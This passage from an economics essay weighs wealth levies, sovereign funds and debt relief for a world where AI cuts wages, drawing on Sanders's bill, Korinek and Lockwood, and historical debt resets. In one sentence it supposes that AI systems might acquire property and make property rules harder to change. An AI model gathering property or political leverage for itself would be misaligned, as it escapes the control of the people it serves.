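Sanders's bill would take half the companies' ownership once and then pay out 5 percent of that half each year, which makes it very different from the last row. The payout comes to 2.5 percent of the companies' value a year, less than either harvesting rate.

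Korinek and Lockwood assume that the AI system invests the same proportion of its resources however much it is taxed, and that the government can collect the tax. If AI systems owned nearly everything, I would worry more about whether the government could collect the tax than about the exact rate.

 

### Where the comparison with past resets breaks down

Most of the earlier resets divided losses after a war or a collapse, whereas a reset after transformative AI would divide gains. Suppose workers earn 60 and owners 40. AI then doubles total output to 200, but workers now earn only 30 and owners 170. Moving 40 from owners to workers leaves owners with 130 and workers with 70, so both groups are better off than before AI. German reformers in 1948 could not offer both groups a gain. However, owners may compare 130 with the 170 they could have had, and they will still have the money and influence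 to resist. People also supported taxing the rich most strongly when they thought the state had favoured the rich. Sanders tries to meet that condition by arguing that AI companies took the public's work without paying, but investors who risked their savings will dispute this.

AI capital may be unusually easy to move, because a company can copy a trained model to another country and its researchers can follow. But data centres can't move, and Growiec and colleagues expect physical equipment to earn most of the income eventually, which would make AI capital easier to tax, at least for a while. If chips last five years, however, owners can shift about a fifth of them abroad each year by installing the replacements elsewhere. A single levy on existing data centres would therefore be hard to escape, but repeated levies would gradually drive them away unless other countries imposed them too.

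Governments may also come to depend less on workers. Babylonian kings freed debtors partly because they needed farmers and soldiers, and governments in the world wars needed conscripts. Tax revenue from wages could also shrink. Korinek and Lockwood show that a state can raise at most (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)) of output from taxes on wages, where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, this maximum falls from 50 percent of output to under 10 percent as capital's share rises from a third to 90 percent. A state funded by taxes on machines has less to fear from a strike. Voters can still remove its leaders, though, and Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. But Norway was already a democracy by then, which is a reason to settle people's claims early.

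Waiting could also make property rules harder to change, if a few owners use their wealth to control politics or if AI systems acquire property. Or it could make them easier to change, because a government with powerful AI could find hidden assets easily and might seize them whenever it liked. Owners would then have even less reason to trust a promise that a levy was the last. Either way, the rules would need protection from whoever was strongest at the time. A constitutional right to a share of the fund's income might help, but only if the courts remained independent.

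### Debt relief after a fall in wages

Debt relief would do little to replace lost wages. The household whose pay fell from 5,000 to 2,500 a month saves 750 if the state halves its mortgage payment, or 30 percent of the lost pay. A family that rents gets nothing. If both parents in a family with a mortgage lose their jobs, cancelling the entire mortgage still leaves them without money for food.

Lenders would bear the losses unless the state stepped in. Suppose 30 million of the example bank's 100 million of loans went to households whose pay has halved. Halving those debts costs 15 million, which wipes out the bank's 8 million of equity and leaves bondholders, depositors or taxpayers to absorb the other 7 million. Repossessing the homes costs 12 million if the bank recovers 60 percent of each loan. But if many banks sell homes at once and recover only 45 percent, the loss is 16.5 million,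 and debt relief becomes cheaper. Each bank would ignore the effect of its sales on the others, so a rule that bound them all could leave them better off.

Sanders's fund could not cover the gap, because the bill bars it from helping any insolvent firm, including a bank. It could pay households, but at $1,023 per person, a family of four would get $4,092 a year towards mortgage payments of $18,000. Pension funds that had lent to the banks would probably also own AI shares, so they could lose on both at once.

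Earlier debtors usually had some way to earn a living once their debts were gone. A Babylonian farmer had a field, and West Germany had factories and customers abroad. Someone whose occupation has disappeared may have no such means, and retraining is a poor investment if AI will soon do the new job too. A regular income, funded by the owners of the machines and paid to renters as well as homeowners, would have to come before debt cancellation. With an extra 1,500 a month, the household in the example would have 4,000 and could probably keep paying its mortgage, so the bank would have no loss to record.

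Some borrowers would still owe more than they could ever repay. Suspending their payments would be enough if wages recovered within a year or two. If wages stayed low, a suspension would only postpone the loss, as it did for lenders to Latin America in the 1980s.
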